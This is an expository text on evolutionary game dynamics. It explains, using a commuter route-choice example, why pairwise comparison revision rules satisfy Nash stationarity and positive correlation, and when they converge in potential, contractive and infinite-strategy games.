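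Positive correlation guarantees that equilibria are rest points. Sandholm proves this geometrically, but there is also an elementary argument. Let m be the highest payoff at an equilibrium x. Subtracting m from every payoff leaves the correlation sum unchanged, so it equals Σᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − m)Vᵢ(x). The term for a strategy in use is zero, because its payoff is m. An unused strategy has a payoff of at most m, and its share can't fall below zero, so Vᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and its term is zero or negative. The sum therefore can't be positive, so positive correlation requires V(x) = 0. The logit rule does not rest at the equilibrium (0.5, 0.5, 0), so it must violate positive correlation. With η at five minutes, its correlation sum there is about −0.63.

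No similar shortcut shows that rest points are equilibria. That has to come from the details of the protocol.

Many drivers can also keep switching routes while the mean dynamic is at rest. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, with copying rates equal to travel times, drivers on route 1 at (0.5, 0.5, 0) copy drivers on route 2 at a total rate of 0.5 × 20 × 0.5 = 5, and drivers on route 2 copy drivers on route 1 at the same rate. These flows cancel only on average, so the shares would wander in a finite town.

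A condition on rest points alone cannot exclude dynamics in which people switch to worse strategies, but positive correlation does. Sandholm (2005), in *Excess Payoff Dynamics and Other Well-Behaved Evolutionary Dynamics*, illustrates this by reversing the replicator dynamic, which leaves its rest points unchanged. Drivers would generate the reversed dynamic if they copied other people's routes only when those routes were slower. From (0.55, 0.45, 0), where the trips on routes 1 and 2 take 21 and 19.5 minutes, they would keep moving from route 2 to route 1 until everyone was on route 1.

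### The population's incentives and the agent's

Nash stationarity and positive correlation, which economists call "incentive properties", relate the movement of the whole population to payoffs. The name can be confused with incentive compatibility, a concept from mechanism design that concerns whether an individual would gain by departing from the prescribed behaviour. In an incentive-compatible auction, for instance, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is really worth to them. Nash stationarity and positive correlation can hold even if each agent could do better with another rule.

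A driver who follows the Smith rule, for example, may settle for route 2 without checking route 1. One driver's choice barely affects traffic, so a driver who secretly checked all the roads at every revision opportunity would usually have a shorter trip than drivers who followed the rule.

Under some assumptions, a rule of the Smith type is optimal for the individual. Barreiro-Gomez and Park (2025), in *Optimal Strategy Revision in Population Games*, consider an agent who plans up to a fixed date and faces a cost for switching. Let vᵢ be the expected payoff over the remaining time, net of future switching costs, for an agent currently using strategy i. Switching to j at rate ρ brings a gain of ρ(vⱼ − vᵢ) per unit of time and costs qρ²/2, where q is a constant. The best rate is then (vⱼ − vᵢ)/q if vⱼ > vᵢ, and zero otherwise. This is the Smith formula with look-ahead values in place of current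 payoffs, and Barreiro-Gomez and Park show that it satisfies versions of both Nash stationarity and positive correlation. But an agent would need to foresee the traffic to calculate those values. They coincide with current payoffs only when the planning horizon shrinks to zero, so the result only weakly justifies the ordinary, myopic Smith rule as individually rational behaviour.

Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, which is how much better it would have done by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025) give numerical examples of evolutionary dynamics that don't keep regret finite. A modeller who wants guarantees about individual performance therefore has to establish them separately.

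### Why pairwise comparison has both properties

In *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, Sandholm (2013) uses sign preservation to prove that every pairwise comparison dynamic satisfies Nash stationarity and positive correlation.

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point because no agent has a better strategy to switch to.

For the converse, suppose that no strategy's share is changing at some state x. Agents might still be switching, with arrivals and departures in balance. We can rule this out by ranking the strategies by payoff.

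1. Nobody leaves the best strategy, because no alternative pays more.
2. Its share isn't changing, so nobody can be joining it either.
3. Users of the second-best strategy could leave only for the best one. Nobody is joining that, so nobody leaves the second-best strategy. Its share is constant too, so nobody joins it.
4. Users of the third-best strategy could leave only for the two above it, which nobody is joining. The same reasoning continues down to the worst strategy.

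(Strategies with equal payoffs can share a rank, since no agent switches between them.) At a rest point, then, no agent switches. If some agents were using a strategy i while another strategy j had a higher payoff, sign preservation would make ρᵢⱼ positive and some of them would switch to j, a contradiction. Every strategy in use must therefore have the highest payoff, so x is a Nash equilibrium.

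The ranking argument requires only that agents switch exclusively to strategies with higher payoffs. Pairwise proportional imitation meets this condition, so no agent switches at its rest points either. However, the final step requires a positive probability of switching to every better strategy, which imitation does not provide.

If 1,000 drivers who follow the Smith rule reached a split of exactly 500 on route 1 and 500 on route 2, no driver would ever switch. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, the split would last only until the next driver copied someone on the other route.

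For positive correlation, consider what each switch contributes to the correlation sum. Agents move from i to j at the rate xᵢρᵢⱼ. This flow adds pⱼ at the strategy they join and subtracts pᵢ at the strategy they leave. Adding up all the flows gives

Σᵢ pᵢVᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ φᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ)(pⱼ − pᵢ)

where φᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ) is the switch rate, and the last bracket is the payoff gain that multiplies it. No term can be negative. If j pays more than i, both the rate and the gain are positive, and if it doesn't, the rate is zero. The sum can be zero only if every term is zero, which means that nobody is switching and V(x) = 0. Whenever the population is moving, the correlation sum must be positive.

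At the starting state, three flows are at work:

- from route 3 to route 1: 0.6 × 19 × 19 = 216.6
- from route 3 to route 2: 0.6 × 16 × 16 = 153.6
- from route 2 to route 1: 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8

They add up to 372, which matches the figure obtained by multiplying payoffs by movements.

The identity also shows that the correlation sum is the total rate at which switching agents raise their own payoffs, measured at current payoffs. With the commuters' switch rate of 0.01 per minute saved, the switches made at the starting state save 3.72 minutes a day, averaged over all drivers.

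Grouping the terms of the same sum by pairs of strategies extends the result to many other rules. Martins, Certório and Hankins (2024), in *Counterclockwise Dissipativity, Potential Games and Evolutionary Nash Equilibrium Learning*, point out that positive correlation holds whenever the net flow between any two strategies runs towards the one with the higher payoff. Individual agents may therefore switch to a lower-payoff strategy, as dissatisfied imitators sometimes do, as long as the flow in the opposite direction is larger.

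### Everyone on route 3

Imitation and pairwise comparison differ most when the whole town drives on route 3. Trips on routes 1, 2 and 3 then take 10, 15 and 35 minutes. Any driver could save 25 minutes by switching to route 1, but imitators have nobody there to copy, so this state is a rest point under imitation.

Under the Smith rule, route 1 gains drivers at a rate of 25 and route 2 at a rate of 20, while route 3 loses them at a rate of 45. On the commuters' scale, drivers initially leave route 3 at a rate of 45 per cent of all drivers per day. The correlation sum is 25² + 20² = 1,025.

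Sandholm shows that the rest points of imitative dynamics are exactly the restricted equilibria, the states that would be Nash equilibria if unused strategies didn't exist. The three-route game has four of them, namely (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the three states where everyone takes the same road. Only (0.5, 0.5, 0) is a Nash equilibrium of the full game, and it is the only rest point of the Smith dynamic.

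Imitation nevertheless satisfies positive correlation. Under the replicator dynamic, the correlation sum equals Σᵢ xᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)², the variance of payoffs across agents. It is 74.4 at the starting state and zero whenever all agents earn the same payoff, even a poor one. For imitative dynamics in general, the percentage growth rates of the strategies in use are ordered by their payoffs, so any growing strategy has a higher payoff than any shrinking one. This aligns growth with payoffs more strongly than pairwise comparison guarantees, but it does not cover strategies with no users.

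The false rest points are at least unstable. Sandholm notes that no solution that starts with every strategy in use converges to one of them. But a continuous dynamic moves slowly near its rest points, so leaving them takes time. Suppose that one driver in a thousand is on route 1, the rest are on route 3, and imitators copy at the commuters' rate of 0.01 per minute saved. Route 1 then needs about 19 days to reach a tenth of the traffic. Under the Smith rule it takes about half a day, even if no one starts on route 1. If route 2 has no users, the imitators move to another false rest point, with everyone on route 1.

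The switching-cost model of Barreiro-Gomez and Park offers another way to understand this. Their optimal rule becomes imitative if the cost factor for switching to strategy j is 1/xⱼ. This factor rises as the strategy becomes rarer and grows without limit as its last users disappear. The replicator dynamic therefore suits cases where adopting an unfamiliar strategy is prohibitively hard, but it poorly describes drivers who can find little-used routes on a map.

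| Rule | Are all equilibria at rest? | Are all rest points equilibria? | Positive correlation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | yes | no | yes |
| Best response | yes | yes | yes |
| Logit | approximately | approximately | approximately |
| Comparison with the average (BNN) | yes | yes | yes |
| Pairwise comparison | yes | yes | yes |

The entries for best response use versions of the properties that allow several directions of movement at one state. The entries for the logit rule become exact if we replace every payoff pᵢ with pᵢ − η ln xᵢ, which adds a larger bonus for rarer strategies. When η is small, the bonus matters only for strategies that hardly anyone uses.

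### Hybrid rules

People do copy one another, and a second theorem shows that imitation conflicts with Nash stationarity only when agents use it exclusively. Suppose that agents combine two protocols, with mean dynamics V and W, using positive weights a and b. The mean dynamic is linear in the switch rates, so the combination has the mean dynamic H = aV + bW. If V satisfies positive correlation and W satisfies both positive correlation and Nash stationarity, then H satisfies both.

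Sandholm's proof relies on correlation sums adding up in the same way. The sum for H is a times the sum for V plus b times the sum for W, and neither term can be negative.

- At a Nash equilibrium, positive correlation makes both V and W zero, so H is zero.
- At any other state, W is not zero, so its correlation sum is positive. The sum for V is at least zero. The sum for H is therefore positive, and H can't be zero.

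This establishes Nash stationarity. It also establishes positive correlation, because H can be nonzero only at states that are not equilibria, where its correlation sum is positive. The argument requires V and W to satisfy positive correlation, since otherwise they could cancel out and create a rest point at a state where neither protocol had one.

Sandholm first used this approach in 2005 to make imitation satisfy Nash stationarity, adding a small amount of comparison with the population's average payoff. Using pairwise comparison instead requires less information, because agents don't need to know that average.

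The theorem holds for any positive weight, but the weight affects the speed. Suppose the Smith rule has a hundredth of the weight of imitation and everyone starts on route 3. On the commuters' scale, direct choice initially sends 0.25% of drivers to route 1 each day, and imitation then multiplies them. Route 1 reaches a tenth of the traffic after about ten days, roughly twenty times as long as under the Smith rule alone. With a weight of one in a million, the population would still leave the initial state, but until then an observer might reasonably mistake it for a rest point.

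### Well-behaved rules

In the 2005 paper, Sandholm called a dynamic "well-behaved" if it satisfies three conditions in every game: Nash stationarity, positive correlation, and solutions that are unique for each starting state and change continuously with it. The third condition excludes the best response dynamic.

Control engineers have since adopted the term but dropped that condition. In *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications*, Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025) assume the two incentive properties, describe rules that have them as well-behaved, and include best response among these rules. Jeng and Martins formally define well-behaved rules by the same two properties. They consider Lipschitz continuous rules for simplicity, but note that a more general notion of solution would allow discontinuous ones.

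The engineers' definition also separates the revision rule from the game. It applies to any state x together with any list of payoffs p, whether or not some game produces those payoffs at that state. Nash stationarity then means that the population is at rest exactly when every strategy in use has the highest payoff in p. This matters for payoff mechanisms with memory, such as a toll that depends on last week's traffic, because the same state can have different payoffs on different days. The proofs for pairwise comparison carry over without change because they use only the current payoffs.

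A convergence proof that uses only Nash stationarity and positive correlation applies to every well-behaved rule, so an engineer who designs a toll does not need to know which of these rules drivers follow. Jeng and Martins' analysis depends on the rule only through its correlation sum, which for a well-behaved rule is zero when all agents use best-paying strategies and positive otherwise. The class is also broad. By a proposition from Martins and colleagues, a mixture of rules is well-behaved if it puts some weight on pairwise comparison or on comparison with the average, and if every other component satisfies positive correlation.

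Pure imitation does not belong to the class. The introduction to Jeng and Martins' paper lists the replicator rule among the well-behaved rules, but their definition of those rules excludes it, and their definition of hybrid rules explicitly leaves out pure imitation. One example in the paper also misprints the replicator rule as xᵢ[pⱼ − pᵢ]₊, using the share of the agent's current strategy instead of the candidate's share xⱼ. A later example has the correct factor.

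The subscript matters because the misprinted rule, with xᵢ, would satisfy both Nash stationarity and positive correlation. The switching rate would depend on the share of agents using the agent's current strategy, so an agent could move to an unused one. The flow from i to j would be xᵢ²[pⱼ − pᵢ]₊, which is positive whenever j has a higher payoff than i and someone is using i. When everyone is on route 3, xᵢ is 1 for every driver and the misprinted rule coincides with the Smith rule.

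### One starting state, two equilibria

Neither property guarantees that the population reaches an equilibrium. Payoffs change as agents switch strategies, and in some games agents can keep switching to better strategies for ever. The properties do not guarantee efficiency either. Jeng and Martins describe positive correlation as movement towards a higher average payoff, but this is true only if payoffs stay fixed while agents switch. From (0.45, 0.55, 0), drivers who leave route 2 for route 1 save a minute and a half each, but the average trip gets longer as the town approaches equilibrium.

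In games with several equilibria, Nash stationarity makes every equilibrium a rest point and does not select among them. In Sandholm's example, 123 Coordination, agents meet in pairs and choose strategy 1, 2 or 3. If their choices match, each receives a payoff equal to the strategy's number, and otherwise both receive nothing. The expected payoffs to the three strategies are x₁, 2x₂ and 3x₃, where xᵢ is the share of agents choosing strategy i. The game has seven equilibria, three in which everyone chooses the same strategy and four in which several strategies are in use. If everyone chooses strategy 1, everyone earns 1, and a lone agent who switched to strategy 3 would earn nothing. A population that follows the Smith rule therefore stays at this equilibrium, although coordinating on strategy 3 would triple everyone's payoff.

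Two rules that satisfy both Nash stationarity and positive correlation can lead from the same starting state to different equilibria. In 123 Coordination, strategies 1, 2 and 3 have payoffs of 0.605, 0.4 and 0.585 at the state (0.605, 0.2, 0.195). Under the Smith rule, agents starting from this state leave strategy 2 at nearly equal rates for strategies 1 and 3. Strategy 3's payoff rises three times as much per newcomer as strategy 1's, so strategy 3 soon overtakes and the whole population ends up using it. Under the mixture of imitation with a hundredth part of the Smith rule, most of those who leave strategy 2 copy users of strategy 1, because there are three times as many of them as users of strategy 3. Strategy 1 therefore stays ahead, and the whole population ends up using it, with a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

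## When the population reaches equilibrium

In 123 Coordination, two rules led the population from the same starting state to different equilibria, but under both rules it reached an equilibrium. To prove that the population always does so in some class of games, mathematicians usually look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises along the dynamic and is lowest at the equilibria. The energy of a marble in a bowl is an example. Friction lowers it until the marble lies at the bottom, so we know where the marble will end up without calculating its path. Avoiding that calculation is useful because, as Sandholm notes, explicit solutions of evolutionary dynamics are almost never available.

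### Potential games

A potential game is a population game whose payoffs are the gradient of a single function f of the state, called the potential. In symbols, Fᵢ(x) = ∂f/∂xᵢ for every strategy i. The three-route game has the potential

f(x) = −(10x₁ + 10x₁² + 15x₂ + 5x₂² + 30x₃ + 2.5x₃²)

The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is −(10 + 20x₁), the payoff to route 1, and the derivatives for the other two routes likewise equal their payoffs. If the roads start empty and drivers join one at a time until each road carries its current traffic, the potential f is minus the average travel time that drivers face at the moment they join. It equals −24.5 at the starting state (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and reaches its maximum, −16.25, at the equilibrium (0.5, 0.5, 0).

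By the chain rule, the potential changes along the dynamic at the rate

df/dt = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)Vᵢ = Σᵢ FᵢVᵢ

The potential's rate of change equals the correlation sum. Positive correlation makes this sum positive whenever the population is moving, so the potential rises until the population comes to rest. The negative of the potential is therefore a Lyapunov function.

At the starting state, the potential rises at a rate of 372 under the Smith rule. A step of 0.01 time units (one day on the commuters' scale) moves the population to (0.32, 0.29, 0.39) and raises the potential to about −21.1. The gain of 3.43 is slightly less than the 3.72 that a constant rate would give, because routes 1 and 2 slow down as they fill.

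A quantity can keep rising forever without approaching its maximum, so the proof needs one more step. Suppose the population kept returning to the neighbourhood of some state that is not a rest point. The potential would rise by at least some fixed amount on each visit, because the payoffs and the movement are continuous. After enough visits, the potential would exceed its maximum, which is impossible. The population must therefore approach the set of rest points, which by Nash stationarity are the Nash equilibria.

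This argument does not depend on the functions φᵢⱼ, so it covers every pairwise comparison rule, including those that treat users of different strategies differently. It also covers hybrids of imitation and pairwise comparison. Pure imitation also satisfies positive correlation, so it comes to rest in every potential game, but possibly at a false rest point. For example, if everyone starts on route 3, the potential stays at −32.5 forever.

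The potential also rises as the population moves from (0.45, 0.55, 0) to the equilibrium, even though the average trip gets longer. A rising potential therefore does not mean that the agents are better off.

123 Coordination is also a potential game, with f(x) = ½(x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²). The potential is 0.28 at the state (0.605, 0.2, 0.195), 0.5 when everyone uses strategy 1 and 1.5 when everyone uses strategy 3. Both of the paths from that state lead uphill, which is why the potential could not tell us which one the population would take. (Minus the potential is not equally low at all seven equilibria, so it is a Lyapunov function only in a looser sense. The convergence argument needs only the steady rise.)

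A routing game is still a potential game when routes share roads. Kara, Martins and Arcak (2022), in *Population Games With Erlang Clocks*, simulate a network in which route 3 shares one road with route 1 and another with route 2. An extra driver on route 3 delays the users of route 1 exactly as much as an extra driver on route 1 delays the users of route 3, because both delays arise on the road they share. This symmetry allows all the payoffs to be derived from one function. Under the Smith rule, the population settles with shares of about 0.349, 0.513 and 0.137 on routes 1, 2 and 3, where all three routes have the same delay.

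### Contractive games

Many games lack this symmetry. Suppose traffic on route 2 also crosses route 1 and adds 5x₂ minutes to the trip on route 1, while drivers on route 1 delay nobody on route 2. No potential can produce these payoffs. But the roads still get slower as they fill, and a different class of games captures that property.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, study games in which movement towards a set of strategies never raises their payoffs relative to those abandoned. Formally, for any two states x and y,

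Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)(Fᵢ(y) − Fᵢ(x)) ≤ 0

The game is strictly contractive if the sum is negative whenever x and y differ. Hofbauer and Sandholm called such games "stable", and Kara and Martins explain that the name later changed to "contractive" because "stable" could be confused with the stability of a dynamical system. Others call them "monotone".

In the original three-route game, the sum is −20(y₁ − x₁)² − 10(y₂ − x₂)² − 5(y₃ − x₃)², so the game is strictly contractive. For example, if a tenth of the drivers move from route 3 to route 1, route 1 becomes two minutes slower and route 3 half a minute faster. The game with the junction is also strictly contractive because the extra term, −5(y₁ − x₁)(y₂ − x₂), is too small to outweigh the squares. Any potential game with a concave potential is contractive, including every congestion game where delays grow with traffic.

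123 Coordination is a potential game but not a contractive one. If a tenth of the population moves from strategy 1 to strategy 3, the payoff to strategy 3 rises by 0.3 and the payoff to strategy 1 falls by 0.1, so switching from 1 to 3 becomes more attractive.

Kara and colleagues use "good" rock-paper-scissors as an example of a contractive game that is not a potential game. In this game, a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. In their version, a win adds 3 and a loss subtracts 2. When a tenth of the population moves from rock to paper, the payoff to paper falls by 0.3, because there is less rock to beat, and the payoff to rock falls by 0.2. The payoff to the new strategy therefore falls relative to the old one. If wins and losses are equal in size, the two payoffs fall equally and the contraction condition holds with equality, as in all symmetric zero-sum games. If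 a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the condition fails.

Rock-paper-scissors has no potential. Suppose the population moves in a circle around the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors and back to mostly rock. At every point of the circle, agents on balance switch to strategies with higher payoffs, so a potential would have to rise all the way round. This is impossible, because it would also have to return to its original value when the population returned to its starting point.

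### Why positive correlation is not enough

The Nash equilibria of a contractive game form a convex set, which is typically a single state. Hofbauer and Sandholm warn that a single equilibrium doesn't guarantee convergence, since most known examples of populations that never settle come from games with only one.

Contractive games do have a helpful geometric property. If x\* is an equilibrium, then at any other state x

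Σᵢ (x\*ᵢ − xᵢ)Fᵢ(x) ≥ 0

so the payoff vector never points away from x\*. A population that moved exactly in the direction of the payoffs would get closer to the equilibrium or keep the same distance. But positive correlation requires only an acute angle between the movement and the payoffs. If the payoffs point sideways, a movement at an acute angle to them can still lead away from the equilibrium.

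In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the payoff vector is always perpendicular to the line from the current state to the equilibrium. At the state (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), for example, the payoffs are 0 for rock, 0.4 for paper and −0.4 for scissors. Suppose half of the scissors players now switch, equal numbers going to rock and paper. They all raise their payoffs, so the movement satisfies positive correlation, but it takes the population to (0.65, 0.25, 0.1), which is further from equilibrium.

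Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a revision rule that satisfies both Nash stationarity and positive correlation, yet sends the population into a permanent cycle from many starting states. Agents compare a candidate strategy's payoff with the population's average, as under BNN, but almost stop switching to a strategy when the one it beats is earning clearly more than average. Because the rule uses the average payoff, it is not a pairwise comparison rule, so the example does not settle whether pairwise comparison can cycle in a contractive game.

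### The convergence theorem for impartial rules

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that pairwise comparison always converges in contractive games if the rule is also impartial, meaning that the function that turns a payoff gain into a switch rate does not depend on the current strategy (φᵢⱼ = φⱼ). The Smith rule is impartial, and so is the nonlinear rule under which drivers switch with probability 1 − e^(−d/10).

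Contractive games have no ready-made Lyapunov function that works for every rule, so the proof builds one out of the rule itself. Let ψⱼ(d) be the integral of φⱼ from 0 to d, which is zero when d is negative, and define

Ψ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ ψⱼ(Fⱼ(x) − Fᵢ(x))

For the Smith rule, ψⱼ(d) is half the square of the gain, so Ψ is half the sum, over all pairs of strategies i and j, of xᵢ times the squared gain from switching from i to j.

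The following proof uses Rᵢ = Σₖ ψₖ(Fₖ − Fᵢ), the contribution of a single user of strategy i to Ψ, so that Ψ = Σᵢ xᵢRᵢ.

1. Ψ is never negative. It is zero only if no strategy in use has a better alternative, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.
2. Ψ can change because payoffs change or because agents change strategy. Differentiating gives dΨ/dt = Σᵢ Vᵢ(dFᵢ/dt) + Σᵢ VᵢRᵢ.
3. The sum with dFᵢ/dt compares the payoff changes of growing and shrinking strategies. In a contractive game it is zero or negative.
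4. In the other sum, each agent who switches from j to i replaces Rⱼ with Rᵢ. Strategy i has the higher payoff, so every gain still available from i is smaller than the corresponding gain from j. Impartiality means that the same functions ψₖ apply to both, so Rᵢ is smaller than Rⱼ and the switch lowers Ψ.
5. Ψ therefore falls as long as anyone is switching. By the ranking argument that established Nash stationarity, switching stops only at a Nash equilibrium.

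At the commuters' starting state, R₁ is 0, R₂ is half of 3², or 4.5, and R₃ is half the sum of 19² and 16², or 308.5, so Ψ = 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 308.5 = 186. Changes in travel times contribute −5,895 to the rate of change of Ψ, since routes 1 and 2 slow down as they fill and route 3 speeds up as it empties. Drivers' moves to routes where they have less left to gain by switching again contribute −6,438. After the step of 0.01, Ψ is about 86.

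The theorem guarantees that the population converges from every starting state and stays near the equilibria if it starts near them. The game need not be strictly contractive. In rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, the payoff term in the proof is always zero, but switching still lowers Ψ, so the Smith rule leads the population to equilibrium. The replicator dynamic can cycle forever in the same game. Smith had already proved convergence for his own rule in 1984, in his work on traffic.

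### What the Lyapunov function measures

Hofbauer and Sandholm attribute convergence to integrability, which for an impartial rule means that the functions ψⱼ exist. Zusai (2020), in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, objects that this is a mathematical convenience with no clear behavioural meaning. He suggests instead that agents behave as if optimising under hidden constraints. When an agent revises, only some alternatives are available, and switching has a random cost. The agent takes the best available alternative if its payoff advantage exceeds that cost.

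The commuters' rule fits this description well. Each driver considers one random candidate and switches with probability 0.02 for every minute saved. Drivers would behave the same way if they faced a new random switching cost each time, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50 minutes, and switched only when the saving exceeded it. A saving of 19 minutes exceeds the cost with probability 0.38. The driver's average gain, after subtracting the cost and counting refusals as zero, is 19²/100, or 3.61 minutes.

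Averaged over all drivers and candidates, the expected net gain from a revision is 1.86 minutes at the starting state, which is Ψ divided by 100, and 0.86 minutes after a day. The Lyapunov function thus measures the gain agents can still expect from revising, net of switching costs. Zusai shows that this net gain falls over time for a broad class of rules when the game is contractive. The gross gain, before switching costs are subtracted, need not fall steadily.

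Imitation does not fit the scheme, because an agent's chance of finding an alternative strategy depends on how many others use it. When a strategy has too many users, its payoff falls in a contractive game. But imitators also meet those users more often and therefore copy them more often, which works against the return to equilibrium.

### Without impartiality

Under a pairwise comparison rule, users of a better strategy can abandon it faster than users of a worse one. In the state (0, 0.9, 0.1), for example, routes 1, 2 and 3 take 10, 24 and 30.5 minutes. Under the commuters' rule, drivers leave route 2 at a rate of 14 per cent per day and route 3 at 27 per cent. If drivers on route 2 were three times as responsive, they would leave at a rate of 42 per cent per day, faster than drivers leave route 3, even though route 2 takes less time.

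The fourth step of the proof then fails. With the tripled function, R₂ is 3 × ½ × 14² = 294, while R₃ is ½ × (20.5² + 6.5²), or about 231. A driver who moves from route 3 to route 2 saves 6.5 minutes but raises Ψ. Impartiality rules this out. If the functions φⱼ also increase with the payoff gain, impartiality ensures that users of better strategies leave them at lower percentage rates.

In this example, the many drivers who leave for route 1 outweigh the effect, and the potential guarantees convergence in any case. Hofbauer and Sandholm state that in contractive games without a potential, convergence can fail for some pairwise comparison rules. Kara and colleagues add that it can fail even in strictly contractive games. Neither paper includes a worked example of a rule that cycles, though Kara and colleagues refer to an exercise in Sandholm's 2010 textbook.

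Impartiality is sufficient for convergence but may be stronger than necessary. Kara and Martins point out that it requires agents whose strategies have equal payoffs to revise at the same rate, and they relax it for agents whose clocks run at different speeds.

Changes in timing that affect all agents equally matter less. Kara and colleagues consider strategies that consist of m consecutive tasks, each with an exponentially distributed duration, where the agent can revise only after the last one. The waiting times then follow an Erlang distribution, which fits many measurements of travel times better than the exponential. In potential games, every pairwise comparison rule still leads to equilibrium, regardless of the number of tasks and how fast agents complete them. In strictly contractive games, Kara and colleagues prove convergence for impartial rules if agents complete tasks quickly enough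 compared with the switch rates. It is an open question whether slower agents would also converge.

They calculate that, in good rock-paper-scissors with four tasks per strategy, a rate of about 5.8 tasks per unit of time is enough. This appears to be a slip. The calculation uses 4 as the highest total switch rate, but when nearly everyone plays rock, scissors players could gain 2 by switching to rock and 5 by switching to paper, for a total of 7. With 7 in place of 4, their formula gives a required rate of about 10.1.

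### Stability near an equilibrium

*Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) starts from the premise that a typical game with many strategies satisfies none of the known conditions for global convergence. A more modest question is whether a population already near a particular equilibrium will return to it, and the answer depends only on payoffs near that equilibrium.

The classic condition comes from biology. A Nash equilibrium x\* is an evolutionarily stable state, or ESS, if

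Σᵢ (yᵢ − x\*ᵢ)Fᵢ(y) < 0

for every nearby state y that would earn as much as x\* at the payoffs prevailing at x\*. In other words, if the population drifted to y, a small group that still divided itself among the strategies in the proportions of x\* would earn more than the average. (Biologists originally applied the condition to a single mixed strategy that all animals play, and the S in the abbreviation often stands for "strategy".)

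A regular ESS satisfies two slightly stronger requirements. Every unused strategy must have a strictly lower payoff than those in use, and the advantage of x\* over y must grow at least in proportion to the distance between them. Suppose strategy 1 always has payoff 1 and strategy 2 has payoff x₁ − ε. If ε is positive, the state where everyone uses strategy 1 is a regular ESS. If ε is zero, strategy 2 also has payoff 1 at that state, so the state is an ESS but not a regular one. The proportional growth requirement matters only when payoffs are nonlinear.

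Sandholm proves that any regular ESS is asymptotically stable under every impartial pairwise comparison rule. A population that starts close enough to the ESS stays close and eventually returns to it. The proof uses a modified version of the function Ψ from the theorem on contractive games. Similar proofs cover the best response rule and the rules, including BNN, that compare each candidate separately with the average payoff. Ross Cressman had shown in 1997 that a population revising by imitation also returns to a regular ESS in all but degenerate cases. Some economists had doubted that the biologists' condition could guarantee stability under rules so unlike natural selection, but these results show that it does for the main families of rules.

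In 123 Coordination, each of the three states where everyone makes the same choice is a regular ESS, because a lone deviator would earn nothing. The theorem gives no bound on how far the population can stray from such a state and still return. Under the Smith rule, a population with 60.5 per cent of agents on strategy 1 can end up with everyone on strategy 3. The equilibria where agents use several strategies are not evolutionarily stable, because if slightly more agents choose one of those strategies, its payoff rises and others switch to it.

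### Infinitely many strategies

In some games, agents choose from a continuum of strategies. A commuter can leave home at any moment of the morning, for example, and a firm can charge any price. The population state is then a probability distribution over the continuum, and the sums in the mean dynamic become integrals. Agents draw candidate strategies from a fixed distribution, usually a uniform one, instead of from a finite list.

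Pairwise comparison still satisfies Nash stationarity when the strategy set is infinite. Anderson, Li and colleagues prove in *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (2023) that impartial pairwise comparison still leads to equilibrium in contractive games. They derive this from a general theory of dynamics that dissipate a kind of stored energy, and recover a result Man-Wah Cheung published in 2014.

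The convergence is "weak", meaning that the average of any continuous function of the strategies approaches its equilibrium value. For example, if everyone departs at 8:00 in equilibrium, a population whose departure times all approach 8:00 converges in this sense, even while nobody departs at exactly 8:00. Under a stricter definition that ignored the distance between strategies, a population departing at 8:01 would be as far from equilibrium as one departing at noon.

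The theorem also needs the set of strategies to be compact, which excludes, for example, the whole real line. On an infinite line, a game that rewards agents for differing from one another would keep spreading the population out forever. Payoffs must also vary smoothly with the population's distribution, a requirement that the war of attrition violates. In that game, two animals wait for a prize, and the one that waits longer gets it. Both animals' payoffs fall with the time until the first one leaves. An animal that quits just after its opponent rather than just before gains the whole prize, so its payoff jumps.

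If the animals can choose only from a finite list of waiting times, the war of attrition is a contractive game. Anderson and colleagues show that these finite versions converge to equilibrium while the version with a continuum of waiting times does not. They also construct a variant with continuous payoffs and verify that it converges.

Since nobody can simulate infinitely many strategies directly, it matters when a finite list is a good substitute. Anderson (2025), in *Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games*, proves that over any fixed time span the solution for n strategies approaches the true one as n grows. Three assumptions about the switch rates suffice:

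- They never exceed some fixed bound.
- They are Lipschitz continuous in both the current strategy and the candidate.
- They are Lipschitz continuous in the population's distribution.

Impartial pairwise comparison meets all three if the payoffs are Lipschitz continuous and the functions φⱼ are Lipschitz continuous in the payoff gain and the candidate. The starting distribution and the distribution of candidates must also approach their true counterparts as n grows.

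This does not establish what happens in the long run, because adding strategies may slow the population down. Anderson calls a family of finite approximations choice-mobile if they all converge at a speed that does not depend on n. Otherwise, the family has choice paralysis. Under the same assumptions about switch rates, if the family is choice-mobile, the infinite game converges if and only if the limits of its approximations converge, and both converge to the same distribution. Anderson does not show that pairwise comparison rules are choice-mobile, but he proves that paralysis arises whenever the population's speed shrinks to zero as n grows while its starting point stays a fixed distance from its destination.

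One example is a game in which agents lose 1 if they meet someone with the same strategy and nothing otherwise. With n strategies, the replicator dynamic leads any population that uses all of them to the uniform distribution. With a continuum of strategies and a population spread smoothly over it, no agent meets another with the same strategy, so every strategy has a payoff of zero and the distribution never changes.

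The example is less troubling than the word "stuck" suggests. Any distribution that gives all strategies the same payoff is a Nash equilibrium, so the approximations' only failure is to select one equilibrium among many. The payoffs are also discontinuous, which violates Anderson's assumptions. He argues that a smooth version, in which near matches also reduce payoffs, would get stuck too. But if the range that counts as a near match stays fixed, payoff differences between crowded and empty regions do not vanish as n grows, and neither does the population's initial speed. The argument seems to need a range that narrows as strategies are added.

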